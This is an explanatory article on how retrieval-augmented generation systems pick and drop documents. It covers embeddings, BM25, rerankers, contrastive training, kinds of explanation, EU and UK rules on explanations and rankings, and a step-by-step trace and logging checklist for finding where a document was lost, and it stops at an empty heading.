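# Explaining why retrieval-augmented generation selected one document over another

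## How a retrieval-augmented system chooses its documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search component has fetched for it. On its own, a language model can use only the knowledge stored in its parameters during training, which goes out of date and does not include a company's staff handbook or a client's files. A RAG system therefore keeps a searchable collection of documents, called the corpus. When a question arrives, the search component, called the retriever, picks a few passages from the corpus. The language model, called the generator, then writes the answer from the question and those passages.

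The generator receives only a small part of the corpus, so its answer depends heavily on which passages the retriever selects. Someone who gets a wrong answer about their leave from work, or whose own document is never retrieved, will want to know why the system chose one passage over another. The retriever ranks passages by relevance score, but the scores don't show why one passage ranked above another.

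Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. They joined BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters, to a retriever that Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, had published earlier that year. Their corpus was Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, in some 21 million pieces of 100 words. In the simpler of their two variants, BART worked from the question and one retrieved piece at a time, and the system weighted the results by the retriever's own probabilities:

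p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(piece | question) × p(answer | question, piece)

The sum includes only the few best pieces. Most later systems skip the weighting and paste all the selected pieces into the generator's prompt. Lewis and colleagues also tested their system on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and found that it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when no retrieved piece contained the answer. Explaining why a system selected a document is therefore different from explaining why it gave an answer.

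### From documents to scores

Before any question arrives, the system cuts each document into chunks, which it will store, score and return. A chunk has to be long enough to make sense and short enough to match a query closely. Vuong, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *CORE*, a search system for research agents, use chunks of up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) and start a new one every 768 tokens, so that neighbouring chunks share 256. Cutting at fixed lengths can split an idea in the middle, as Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*. Because the system scores chunks rather than whole documents, a document that answers the question only when read as a whole may have no single chunk that scores well.

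An embedding model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that related texts get nearby lists. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a neural network computes a vector for every token, averages these vectors, and multiplies the average by a matrix to get 3,072 numbers. The system embeds each chunk once and stores the results in an index. When a query comes in, the system embeds it too, and the retriever looks for the chunks with the closest embeddings. A retriever that compares embeddings is called dense.

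The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The dot product q · d multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. Two embeddings that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and two at right angles have a cosine of 0. If every embedding has length 1, the denominator is 1 and the cosine equals the dot product.

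This invented example illustrates the arithmetic with embeddings of three numbers instead of 3,072. An employee types "How much parental leave do contractors get?", and the query's embedding is q = (0.8, 0.6, 0). The corpus holds three chunks, and all the embeddings have length 1.

| Chunk | Embedding | Dot product with q | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on employees' parental leave | (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.768 + 0.168 + 0 | 0.936 |
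| B, on contractors' benefits | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.224 + 0.576 + 0 | 0.80 |
| C, a third candidate | (0.8, 0, 0.6) | 0.64 + 0 + 0 | 0.64 |

The retriever applies a rule called top-k, which keeps the k highest-scoring chunks and drops the rest. With k = 1, it selects only A, so the generator gets a chunk about the wrong group of people. With k = 2, it would have selected B as well. Top-k sets no minimum score, so B, with a score of 0.80, is dropped only because A scored 0.136 higher.

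The retriever can score every chunk when there are only three, but scoring many millions is slow, so large systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search. One common method, which both of the 2020 papers used, links each embedding to a number of its neighbours. The search starts at one embedding, follows links to others closer and closer to the query, and stops when no link leads to a closer one. Karpukhin and colleagues could search 21 million chunks for 995 questions a second this way. The search sometimes misses a chunk that belonged among the best because it can stop before reaching it. The retriever never scored that chunk, so a low score can't explain why it was left out.

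### Keyword scores and rerankers

Dense retrieval has not driven out the older method of matching words. The standard formula, BM25, takes each word of the query, computes

IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

and adds up the results. Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the chunk, L is the chunk's length and L_avg the average length, and IDF (inverse document frequency) is a weight that is larger for words that few chunks contain. The setting k₁ governs how quickly further repetitions of a word stop adding to the score, and b governs how heavily length counts against a chunk.

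These two settings can matter more than expected. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent search a corpus of whole web pages with BM25. Raising k₁ from 0.9 to 10 and b from 0.4 to 1 increased the agent's accuracy from 25.9% to 50.6%. They chose the second pair of values using the same questions they tested on, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated, but it is still large.

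BM25 scores are easy to explain because each is a sum with one term per query word, so one can read off how much "contractors" and "leave" each contributed. But BM25 handles paraphrase poorly. Karpukhin and colleagues give the example of "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", for which the useful passage contains the word "villain". On Natural Questions, their dense retriever put a passage with the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, another question set, BM25 did better, by 68.8% to 63.2%, probably because the people who wrote those questions had the passage in front of them and reused its words. The two methods fail on different questions, and many systems run both and merge the rankings, which Tang and colleagues consider a robust default. In such a hybrid system, a chunk may be selected because of either score or both.

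Dense retrieval is also limited because the embedding model processes each chunk before any query exists, so it never processes the query and the chunk together. This makes the search fast but the score rough. Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, call embedding similarity "a coarse proxy for relevance". Many systems therefore add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the retriever's candidates before some go on to the generator. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a reranker they built from a language model, which takes the query and one chunk as a single input. The prompt contains the question of whether the chunk fits the query, and the score reflects the probability the model assigns to "yes" as the next word, relative to "no".

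This kind of reranker has to run once for every candidate, so it can handle dozens or hundreds of chunks but not millions. The gain is often worth the time. When Meng and colleagues reranked BM25's first 50 results, their agent's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 68.9%. In the parental-leave example, a good reranker would probably put B above A, but only if the retriever had passed B on to it. This is why the retriever's k is usually much larger than the number of chunks the generator finally gets. Vuong and colleagues, for example, retrieve 300 chunks and keep 10. A chunk can therefore be dropped at the approximate search, the retriever's cut or the reranker's cut, and an engineer with the right logs can check each in turn.

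Researchers commonly grade a ranking with NDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain over the first ten results). Someone first has to judge which chunks are relevant. In the simplest version, a relevant chunk at rank i scores 1 / log₂(i + 1), which is 1 at the top, 0.63 in second place, 0.5 in third and 0.29 in tenth. The total is divided by the total for the best possible order, which gives a figure between 0 and 1, where higher is better. If B is the only relevant chunk in the example, the order A, B, C scores 0.63, and moving B to the top with a reranker would raise this to 1. Papers often multiply by 100, as Shanbhogue and colleagues do in reporting 64.9 for their model on ViDoRe V2, a test of document retrieval. NDCG@10 depends only on the positions of the relevant chunks, so it doesn't penalise a retriever that put them there by matching the wrong thing.

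### Agents that search many times

The early systems ran this sequence once per question. By 2026 a language model acting as an agent often runs the search. As Tang and colleagues describe it, the model now decides at run time whether to search, what to search for and when to stop. The agents that Meng and colleagues tested made roughly 30 searches per question. The agents that Vuong and colleagues tested with the CORE system averaged between 5 and 42, depending on the model and the corpus.

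Explaining why a document came up is harder when an agent, rather than a person, wrote the query that the retriever scored. One of the agents' queries in the study by Meng and colleagues was "90+7" in quotation marks, followed by "attendance 61700". Vuong and colleagues join the agent's query to the reasoning text the agent has just produced, so the reasoning also shapes the embedding.

Some agents search without embeddings. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) describes agents that explore a folder of code with exact-match commands such as grep. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) compared grep with dense search on 116 questions about long conversations. Grep did better with every combination of model and agent software when the results went directly into the model's context. When the software wrote the results to a file for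 the agent to open, dense search did better in five of the ten combinations. Dense retrieval is still widely used, and its scores are harder to explain than exact matches.

### What the retriever learns from

The difficulty starts with training. A dense retriever gets its embeddings by contrastive training, which rewards it for placing a query closer to a relevant text than to irrelevant ones. Each training example consists of a query q, a text d⁺ that counts as relevant (the positive) and several texts d⁻ that count as irrelevant (the negatives). The quantity that training tries to make small is, in its basic form,

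loss = −log [ e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( e^(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σ e^(s(q, d⁻)/τ) ) ]

where s is the similarity score and τ, the temperature, is a constant that sets how sharply differences in score count. The fraction in brackets is the share that the positive gets in a contest with the negatives. Suppose the parental-leave query were a training example with B as the positive, A and C as the negatives, and τ = 0.1. The shares would come to 0.76 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.04 for C. Training would then adjust the embedding model's parameters to enlarge B's share.

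Training can make the model score chunk B above chunk A in many ways. The model might move the query towards contractors, move B towards parental leave, or push A away from both. A person could explain that B is the right chunk because the question concerns contractors and A covers only employees. The training data leaves out that reason and only labels each chunk as relevant or not, so any change that raises the right chunk's score lowers the loss.

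The training labels are often sparse. Karpukhin and colleagues treated every passage not marked as relevant as irrelevant by default. For each question, most of their negative examples were the positive passages for other questions in the same training batch. They also added one passage per question that BM25 ranked highly but that lacked the answer. In one comparison, this addition raised the share of questions with an answer among the first five results from 55.8% to 65.8%. Three of their five question sets had no marked passages, so for those they used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer as the positive.

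Zhang and colleagues had a language model produce about 150 million training pairs, then kept about 12 million with a cosine similarity above 0.7 for a second stage of training. An earlier similarity score therefore helped determine what the new retriever would learn to treat as similar. Their loss also ignores any document labelled negative that scores more than 0.1 above the positive, on the assumption that it may be relevant. This is a sensible guard against bad labels, but it would fail in the example. A outscores B by 0.136, so the loss would ignore A, and training would not correct the retriever for ranking it higher. Their reranker is trained only on the labels "yes" and "no", so it too is never trained to give reasons.

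### Numbers without names

If the numbers in an embedding had known meanings, none of this would matter much. Suppose that in the example the first number stood for "parental leave" and the second for "contractors". The score gap between A and B would then split into

- 0.8 × (0.96 − 0.28) = +0.544 for parental leave
- 0.6 × (0.28 − 0.96) = −0.408 for contractors

and the two parts add up to 0.136. That is a real explanation. The system preferred A because A is much more about parental leave, and this outweighed the fact that B is much more about contractors. It even suggests a remedy, since a query with more weight on "contractors" would have brought up B.

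A real embedding has hundreds or thousands of numbers. The retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues uses 768, and the models of Zhang and colleagues use between 1,024 and 4,096. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of these numbers, and the example shows why training doesn't supply one either. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along the query, q becomes (1, 0, 0), A becomes (0.936, −0.352, 0), B becomes (0.8, 0.6, 0) and C becomes (0.64, −0.48, 0.6). The scores are still 0.936, 0.80 and 0.64, and the retriever still selects A. But the whole gap of 0.136 between A and B now comes from the first number, so it no longer divides into one part for parental leave and another for contractors.

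The basic contrastive loss depends on the embeddings only through their similarities, so it is the same for both versions. Shanbhogue and colleagues apply their loss to the first 768 and the first 1,536 numbers as well as to all 3,072, which gives the order of these blocks some significance, but the axes within the first 768 can still be rotated without changing any score. The matrix that produces the final numbers starts out random. One can always split the difference between two real chunks' scores into 3,072 terms that add up exactly, but a reader will learn almost nothing from the list unless someone first recovers concepts from the embedding. Researchers try to do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the embedding as a few features that people can often describe in words.

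## Who asks for reasons, and what each of them needs to know

The people who ask why a RAG system selected a document include users, developers, professionals who must defend a result, and authors whose documents the system left out. Their purposes differ, so an explanation that helps one of them may be no use to another.

A user mostly wants to know whether to rely on the answer. The employee who asked about parental leave for contractors, and got an answer based on a chunk about employees, needs to know that the chunk covers the wrong group. She can see this by opening the chunk, and a breakdown of its similarity score would add little. But this works only if the system shows the sources it really used. Frummet, Slany and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explainable Information Retrieval in the Audit Domain* that assistants such as Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini often give misleading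 or fictitious references.

To find and fix faults, a developer needs to know the true cause of a selection, even when the results look good. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (Anand, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, warns that ranking models can learn shortcuts and so be "right for the wrong reasons". For instance, a retriever might find the correct policy only because the policy's title follows the same pattern as the titles in its training data, and nobody would notice the problem until someone changed the titles.

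Professional searchers have to justify their results to other people. Anand and colleagues list legal, medical, journalistic and patent searchers among those who need control over their results and a record of where the results came from. A patent searcher who reports that no earlier patent covers an invention must also be able to justify what the search left out.

Frummet and colleagues consider what financial auditors would need when using accounting tables, contracts and reports to check a company's transactions for errors and fraud. They suggest that an auditor verifying an expense claim might want a short text linking the claim to the relevant policy and approval records. For a hard question about when a company should have booked its revenue, a diagram connecting contracts, ledger entries and dates might work better. A junior auditor might want detailed textual evidence of inconsistencies,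 and a manager an overview of anomalies across several reports. These are conjectures in a short position paper, and Frummet and colleagues studied no auditors. They say real queries are hard to collect because auditing is a closed field with confidential data. Most of their examples also concern how documents support a figure, which would not tell an auditor why the retriever selected one contract over another.

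Authors usually see only their own document, not the queries for which it was passed over or the documents selected instead. Publishers told the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that Google may move content up or down for unfair reasons and changes its ranking without enough notice, according to the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026). An author who learns why a document was passed over can try to do something about it, and some already rewrite pages to get them selected.

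### Five questions about one search

People who ask "Why did the system choose that?" may mean different things. Suppose a tenant's lawyer asks a RAG system, "Can a landlord keep the deposit if the tenant left early because of damp?" The system searches a corpus of court judgments, passes the five highest-scoring chunks to the generator, and answers that the landlord can.

The top chunk comes from the judgment Archer, in which a tenant left early for a new job and lost the deposit. The second comes from Bright, in which a tenant left a damp house and got the deposit back. A later appeal ruling, Cole, settles the point in favour of tenants, but it isn't among the five. The judgments and the scores below are fictional, and the example assumes that someone has managed to divide the scores among named concepts.

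| | Deposit | Leaving early | Damp | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archer | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Bright | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Archer minus Bright | 0 | +0.22 | −0.18 | +0.04 |

The system selected Archer as a judgment about tenants who leave early and the deposits they paid, since half of its score comes from the deposit and most of the rest from leaving early. Even this explanation is hard to establish with a real embedding. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation*, note that a high similarity score may reflect relevance, a looser relatedness, or little more than shared words.

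The deposit was the main reason for selecting Archer, but it doesn't explain why Archer ranks above Bright, because it adds 0.40 to both scores. Archer ranks higher because leaving early adds more to its score than damp adds to Bright's. This comparison is more useful to the lawyer, whose case depends on the damp.

**Why not Cole?** Opitz and colleagues treat the omission of a document as something to explain alongside the selection of others. Suppose that Cole came sixth, with a score of 0.70, and that the fifth and last chunk selected scored 0.71. Cole had to outscore that chunk to be selected, so an explanation should account for the gap of 0.01 between them rather than the gap of 0.10 between Cole and Archer. If the approximate search had missed Cole, there would be no gap to explain.

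**Why did the list stop at five?** An engineer set k to 5, and nothing in the judgments explains that choice. The lawyer can't ask why Cole is missing unless she already knows it exists. If she doesn't, her best chance of discovering it is to ask about the cut-off, because the answer would show that the next chunk scored only 0.01 lower.

**Did Archer affect the answer?** The reasons above concern only the retriever, so they don't answer this question. An engineer could remove Archer from the prompt and generate the answer again, preferably several times, because a language model's answers can vary between runs. If the answer changes consistently, Archer affected it. Otherwise, the generator may not have used Archer, or it may have taken the same rule from another of the five chunks or from its training. When two chunks support the same answer, it may change only if the engineer removes both.

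Existing tools answer only some of these questions. Anand and colleagues describe EXS, a search system built to show why a document is relevant, why it ranks above another, and how the ranking model interpreted the query. That covers the questions about Archer alone and those comparing it with Bright, but not the cut-off or the effect on the answer. They also distinguish pointwise explanations, which concern one document, from pairwise explanations of a preference between two documents and listwise explanations, which are meant to account for the whole ranking. Someone who needs a pairwise explanation can easily receive a pointwise one, since both come as a list of words or concepts with numbers beside them.

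### Comparisons and true causes

In a 2019 review of research on explanation in philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller concluded that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they don't mention the alternative. An answer to such a question is called a contrastive explanation. It can be short because it needs only the causes that differ between the two cases. The lawyer who asks "Why Archer?" probably has a judgment like Bright in mind. The answer "Because it concerns deposits" is true, but it doesn't explain why the system selected Archer over Bright.

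The survey by Anand and colleagues uses "contrastive explanation" a little differently, to mean an example that differs slightly from the original input and gets the opposite result, such as an edited version of Cole that makes the top five. This is often called a counterfactual explanation. It shows a change that would have been enough to get Cole into the top five, whereas the table compares two existing judgments.

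A contrastive explanation depends heavily on which alternative the selected document is compared with. Archer looks like an excellent choice next to a judgment about parking fines, and a system that picks its own comparisons could make almost any selection look good. The person asking should therefore be able to name the alternative. If she has none in mind, the highest-scoring document that the system did not select is a reasonable default.

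Whatever the comparison, the explanation also has to be true of the system. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what determined the selection. Suppose the retriever had ranked Archer first mainly because it repeats the word "landlord". "Archer concerns a tenant who left early" would still be a sensible reason to read the judgment, but it would be an unfaithful explanation of the ranking. A faithful explanation may show that the document was selected for a bad reason, which is often what a developer is looking for.

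Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they measure substitutes for it. Anand and colleagues define fidelity as the degree to which an explanation can reproduce the model's decisions. For example, researchers can build a simpler model from the explanation and count how often it agrees with the original. Agreement is necessary but not sufficient for a complete explanation. The rule "rank the judgments alphabetically" puts Archer above Bright and Bright above Cole, as the retriever did, but has nothing to do with how the retriever works. Testing other queries would soon show that this rule is wrong, but a rule based on something closely linked to the true cause could match the retriever's rankings on many more queries.

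### What the law requires in December 2026

Some of the main EU and UK rules give individuals a right to reasons for certain decisions about them, and others require companies to publish how their rankings work in general. None gives people a general right to know why a search system ranked one document above another.

The strongest individual right is in Article 15(1)(h) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a decision about someone solely by automated means, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

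The court held that the firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the firm claims that the information includes trade secrets, it must give that information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

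This amounts to a legal demand for faithfulness. According to the Austrian court, Dun & Bradstreet had given the woman a score showing very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal rated her not creditworthy. The firm had also told her that it gave certain data equal weight. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, if there was such a discrepancy, the firm had to explain how it reached the actual result, and that a clear account of a different calculation would not be enough.

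The judgment doesn't deal with document retrieval, but its reasoning could apply there. If a lender let a RAG system pick passages from an applicant's file and refuse the loan with no human involved, the choice of passages would be part of how the lender used the applicant's data, so she could plausibly ask about it. The lawyer's search is different because the system makes no decision about a person. The right also doesn't help an author whose document the system left out.

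The EU's AI Act contains a separate right to an explanation, which applies when an organisation bases a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on the output of certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person who believes that such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can obtain an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". A judgment that a court relied on could well be a main element, but the reason the retriever ranked it above another probably would not be.

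It is also doubtful whether anyone can use this right yet. In 2026 an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the Act's rules on which systems count as high-risk and what their providers must do. These rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as employment and justice, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and doesn't list Article 86 among the exceptions. On a plain reading, the right is therefore in force before the classification it depends on.

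The same postponement covers the Act's duty to keep logs. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a database. Those logs must include the database searched and the input that produced a match. The Act has no such list for document search, so a provider could arguably comply without recording which chunks its retriever considered and dropped. Article 13, which requires providers to make high-risk systems clear enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output, is also postponed. Different transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. As EY summarises them, companies may have to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system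 or that AI generated some content.

Whether the tool in the deposit case would count as high-risk depends on who uses it. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives the example of a high-risk system that helps judges by analysing the facts of a case, selecting precedents and suggesting how they apply. A system that only searches by keyword or area of law is treated as a search engine and is not high-risk. A RAG system to which a judge gives the facts of a case seems closer to the first example, especially if it also applies the precedents. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, which are not binding, exclude systems that lawyers use, as Cuatrecasas (2026) reports.

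The rules on ranking are more relevant to the choice of documents. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms and their business users required search engines to publish the main parameters of their rankings, and the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to do the same for their recommender systems. But a list of parameters doesn't explain why one page outranked another for a particular query.

The UK's rules go further for one company. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, issued on 17 June 2026, requires Google to publish sufficient information about how it ranks unpaid search results. This includes results within AI Overviews and AI Mode, where Google's AI writes an answer from what the search finds, so the duty covers how a very large RAG system selects documents. From 17 December 2026, when the duty takes effect, Google must also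 give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain.

Publishers will still not learn why another page was chosen over theirs, which is the contrastive question most authors would ask. Google has to give individual replies only about manual actions, such as removing a site from its index by hand. A separate channel takes feedback about the effects of ranking changes on UK markets, but the CMA says it isn't meant for complaints solely about one publisher's position relative to another's. The requirement applies only to Google's search services, so it doesn't cover a company's search of its own handbook.

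### When reasons may not be needed

Most users arguably don't need reasons. People have used web search for decades without knowing why one page ranked above another. A developer can measure how often the retriever finds the right chunk on a set of test queries, and users can open the sources. For low-stakes questions, these checks may be enough, and may even work better than an explanation. The employee who opens the chunk about parental leave sees that it covers only employees. A faithful explanation would have been that the chunk strongly matched "parental leave", which might have reassured her.

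Explanations can lead readers to trust a system more than they should. They describe a match between a query and a document, which a reader can easily take as evidence that the document is right. Highlighted words look just as convincing in an outdated judgment as in a current one. User studies are needed to measure how often this misleads people, but Anand and colleagues found that a surprising number of papers on explainable search offer only anecdotal evidence for their explanations.

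Giving reasons also has drawbacks. Anand and colleagues report on ExDocS, a system that reorders documents using features people can understand. Users rated it as more interpretable than EXS, but its rankings got worse. Detailed reasons can also help people manipulate a ranking, so the CMA doesn't expect Google to disclose information that could be used for this.

The argument is weakest when the system has left something out. A good average on test queries doesn't show whether this query is one of the failures, and the lawyer can't open a judgment that isn't on the list. The employee can check with the personnel department before relying on the answer, but the lawyer may give her client the wrong advice because she never saw Cole. A list of the chunks that ranked just below the cutoff would help her more than a detailed account of why Archer came first.

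## Finding the stage at which a document was kept or dropped

The first step in explaining why a document is missing is to find the stage at which it was dropped, mostly through lookups and repeated searches. The document may never have entered the corpus, a filter may have excluded it, or the search may have stopped before reaching it. A list of the chunks just below the cutoff helps only if the retriever scored the document.

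The same work helps answer the question "Why A rather than B?" Both chunks go through the same stages, so the answer is at the stage that kept A and dropped B. If that stage was the reranker, the score to explain is the reranker's rather than the cosine similarity.

The final answer is a poor guide to which stage went wrong. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026), in *From Logs to Faults*, put 300 questions to each of five open-source RAG systems and had language models check every stage of the 1,500 runs. At least one stage was at fault in 551 runs, but 202 of these still ended in a correct answer. Of the 357 wrong answers, 71% came from runs with a fault before the generator. In their invented example, an employee asks what GDPR stands for. The retriever misses the passage that defines it, but the generator answers correctly from its training. The fault does harm only when someone asks about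 a company procedure that wasn't in the generator's training data.

### Nine checks, in order

In this table, X is the document that someone expected to see, or the chunk of it that matters.

| Question | Check | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Was X in the corpus? | Look up its ID and version in the index | If X is missing or out of date, no search could have found the current text |
| Did a filter remove it? | Repeat the search without the access and date filters | If X appears only now, a filter removed it, rightly or wrongly |
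| Did chunking split the passage? | Read the stored chunks that cover it | If no chunk makes sense alone, the split may explain a low score |
| Did the system change the query? | Search again with the user's own words | If X comes up only for those words, the rewriting explains the omission |
| Did approximate search miss it? | Run an exact search with the same query and filters | If X is in the exact top k but not the approximate one, the index missed it |
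| Did it fall below the top-k cutoff? | Find X's rank and score in the exact search | If X ranks below k, the gap to explain is the one between X and the kth chunk |
| Did the reranker place it too low? | Compare X's rank before and after reranking | If X was a candidate but missed the reranker's cut, the reranker's score needs explaining |
| Was there no room for it? | Read the prompt that the generator received | If X made the cut but is missing or shortened, the length limit is the reason |
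| Did the generator ignore it? | Remove X and generate the answer again | If the answer stays the same, X may have made no difference |

Checking the stages in order saves work, because a failure at an early stage makes the later checks pointless. A file in the company's shared folder may be missing from the index. Qdrant, which makes a vector database, advises comparing the number of stored items with the number of indexed vectors, since indexing can fail without an error. The loading step may also discard text on purpose. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that discards chunks of fewer than 20 tokens, and records for each chunk size whether the correct answer survived. Such a filter could easily remove a one-line rule about contractors' leave.

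A filter can make a search miss documents that the user is allowed to see. According to the *README.md* for pgvector, a PostgreSQL extension for vector search, an approximate search applies the filter only after scanning the index. If the scan yields 40 chunks and the user may see 10% of the corpus, about four chunks remain. A permitted chunk ranked 60th overall is lost, although it might have ranked fifth among the permitted ones. An exact search with the same filter will show this loss, but repeating the search without the filter won't. Only someone with the right clearance should run the unfiltered search, and even telling the user that a filter removed something may reveal that a confidential document exists.

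Finding a chunking error requires reading the chunks. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) describes real cases. In one, the chunk began just after the sentence about a company introducing an online booking platform in April 2019. The chunk's first sentence referred to "this user-friendly platform", and the system answered that the documents didn't specify the platform. In another, the question was why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", and the retriever scored it too low to return it.

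Such splits may be common. Leung and colleagues built a program that assigns each wrong answer to a stage. In one set of 832, it assigned 239 to chunking, 262 to retrieval, 59 to reranking and 272 to generation. After they split the text at sentence boundaries, retrieved more chunks and passed more of them on, 534 wrong answers remained. These counts are rough, though, because the program's classifications matched people's on only 57.8% of the 377 errors that both had classified. Of the 161 errors that people traced to retrieval, the program assigned 40 to generation.

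The query that reached the retriever may differ from the question the user typed. Some systems rewrite the question, and a technique called HyDE replaces it with a made-up answer, on the theory that documents look more like answers than like questions. Others first use the model to judge whether it can answer without a search, and may skip the search. Tang and colleagues note that a wrong decision of this kind weakens the answer and leaves no trace of where the loss occurred. But a changed query doesn't necessarily cause a wrong answer. Naveed and colleagues inserted a wrong year into 43 rewritten queries, and only seven of the answers were wrong. The check therefore includes a second search as well as a comparison of the two texts.

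To test for an index miss, one compares the results of the approximate search with those of an exact search, which scores every chunk. Qdrant has an exact mode, which is too slow for a busy service but fine for checking one query. In pgvector, one can run an exact search by switching off the index scan for a single transaction, as the documentation hosted by pgEdge shows. Google Cloud's *Measure vector query recall* describes a built-in function that reports recall, the percentage of returned results that really are closest to the query. Recall is useful for tuning, but a recall of 95% doesn't show whether X was among the missing 5%, so one has to look for X in both lists. If the index missed X, Qdrant's *Measuring ANN Recall* suggests making the search explore more of the graph, which takes longer.

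### A worked trace

Suppose an employee asks her company's system, "Can I claim a taxi home after a late shift?" and it answers that she can't, but she remembers a memo that says she can. The system retrieves 20 candidate chunks, reranks them and passes five to the generator. X is the chunk with the memo's rule, and the scores are invented.

| Stage | X | Last chunk kept |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | 14th, score 0.71 | 20th, score 0.66 |
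| Reranker | 9th, score 0.38 | 5th, score 0.52 |

An engineer finds the memo in the index, and the filters allow her to see it. One chunk, X, contains the whole rule. The system sent her question to the retriever unchanged. The retriever ranked X 14th, as does an exact search, so X was among the 20 candidates. The prompt contains exactly the reranker's first five chunks, so X is missing because of both the reranker's order and the limit of five. X would have reached the generator if the reranker had placed it in the first five, or if the limit had been nine.

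The reranker moved X up five places, so it would be misleading to say that it demoted X. Without the reranker, X would have stayed in 14th place and still missed the cut. X's similarity score of 0.71 was high enough to make it a candidate, so a breakdown of that score would not explain the omission. The explanation needs to account for the gap of 0.14 between X and the fifth chunk in the reranker's scores.

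The engineer should also find out where the limit of five comes from. If someone chose the number, raising it is a simple fix, though it makes the prompt longer and may bring in irrelevant chunks. If the limit is actually a number of tokens, the document was dropped partly because of the length of the other chunks. One very long chunk in third place could have taken the space of several short ones.

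### What the system must log

These checks can explain a past search only if the system kept a record of it. The record should contain:

- the user's question, any rewritten version, and the exact text that the system embedded;
- the user's permissions and the filters in force;
- the versions of the documents, the index and each model, with the chunking and search settings;
- every candidate's ID, rank and score, separately for keyword and dense search if the system uses both;
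- the reranker's score for every candidate, including those it dropped;
- each cutoff, whether a number of chunks or a number of tokens;
- the final prompt and the answer.

Different versions of an index can return different results even when the documents haven't changed. Qdrant warns that HNSW, the usual index of linked embeddings, builds a different graph when the same data is inserted in a different order. It adds that even a correct move from one system to another often gives a recall of 0.85 to 0.95 over the first ten results. Roughly one expected result in ten may therefore be missing for reasons unrelated to its text.

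Naveed and colleagues logged five RAG systems without changing their code by placing a proxy between each system and the outside services it used, such as embedding models and databases. The proxy recorded and timestamped every request and response. Two of the systems searched inside their own process, where the proxy couldn't record the search, so the researchers reconstructed the retrieved chunks from the reranker's input.

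Even a complete log of this kind contains only the chunks that the search returned. If X isn't among them, the log can't show whether X ranked 21st or the index missed it. An engineer has to repeat the search on the same version of the index to find out.

That also limits how far software can automate the trace. Naveed and colleagues built RAGLog, a program that examines the logs of a run in about five seconds, for half a US cent. One of its checks has a language model list the pieces of information that the question requires, then look for each piece in the chunks passed on, in those the reranker dropped, and in the answer. If a piece appears only in the dropped chunks, RAGLog flags the reranker as the likely cause. Measured against labels assigned by other language models, RAGLog found 78% of the faulty stages, and 68% of the stages it flagged were faulty. But if the information is in none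 of the retrieved chunks, RAGLog flags the retriever, although the cause could be a missing document, a filter, a split passage, an index miss or a low score, which need different fixes.

### What search engines' "explain" functions report

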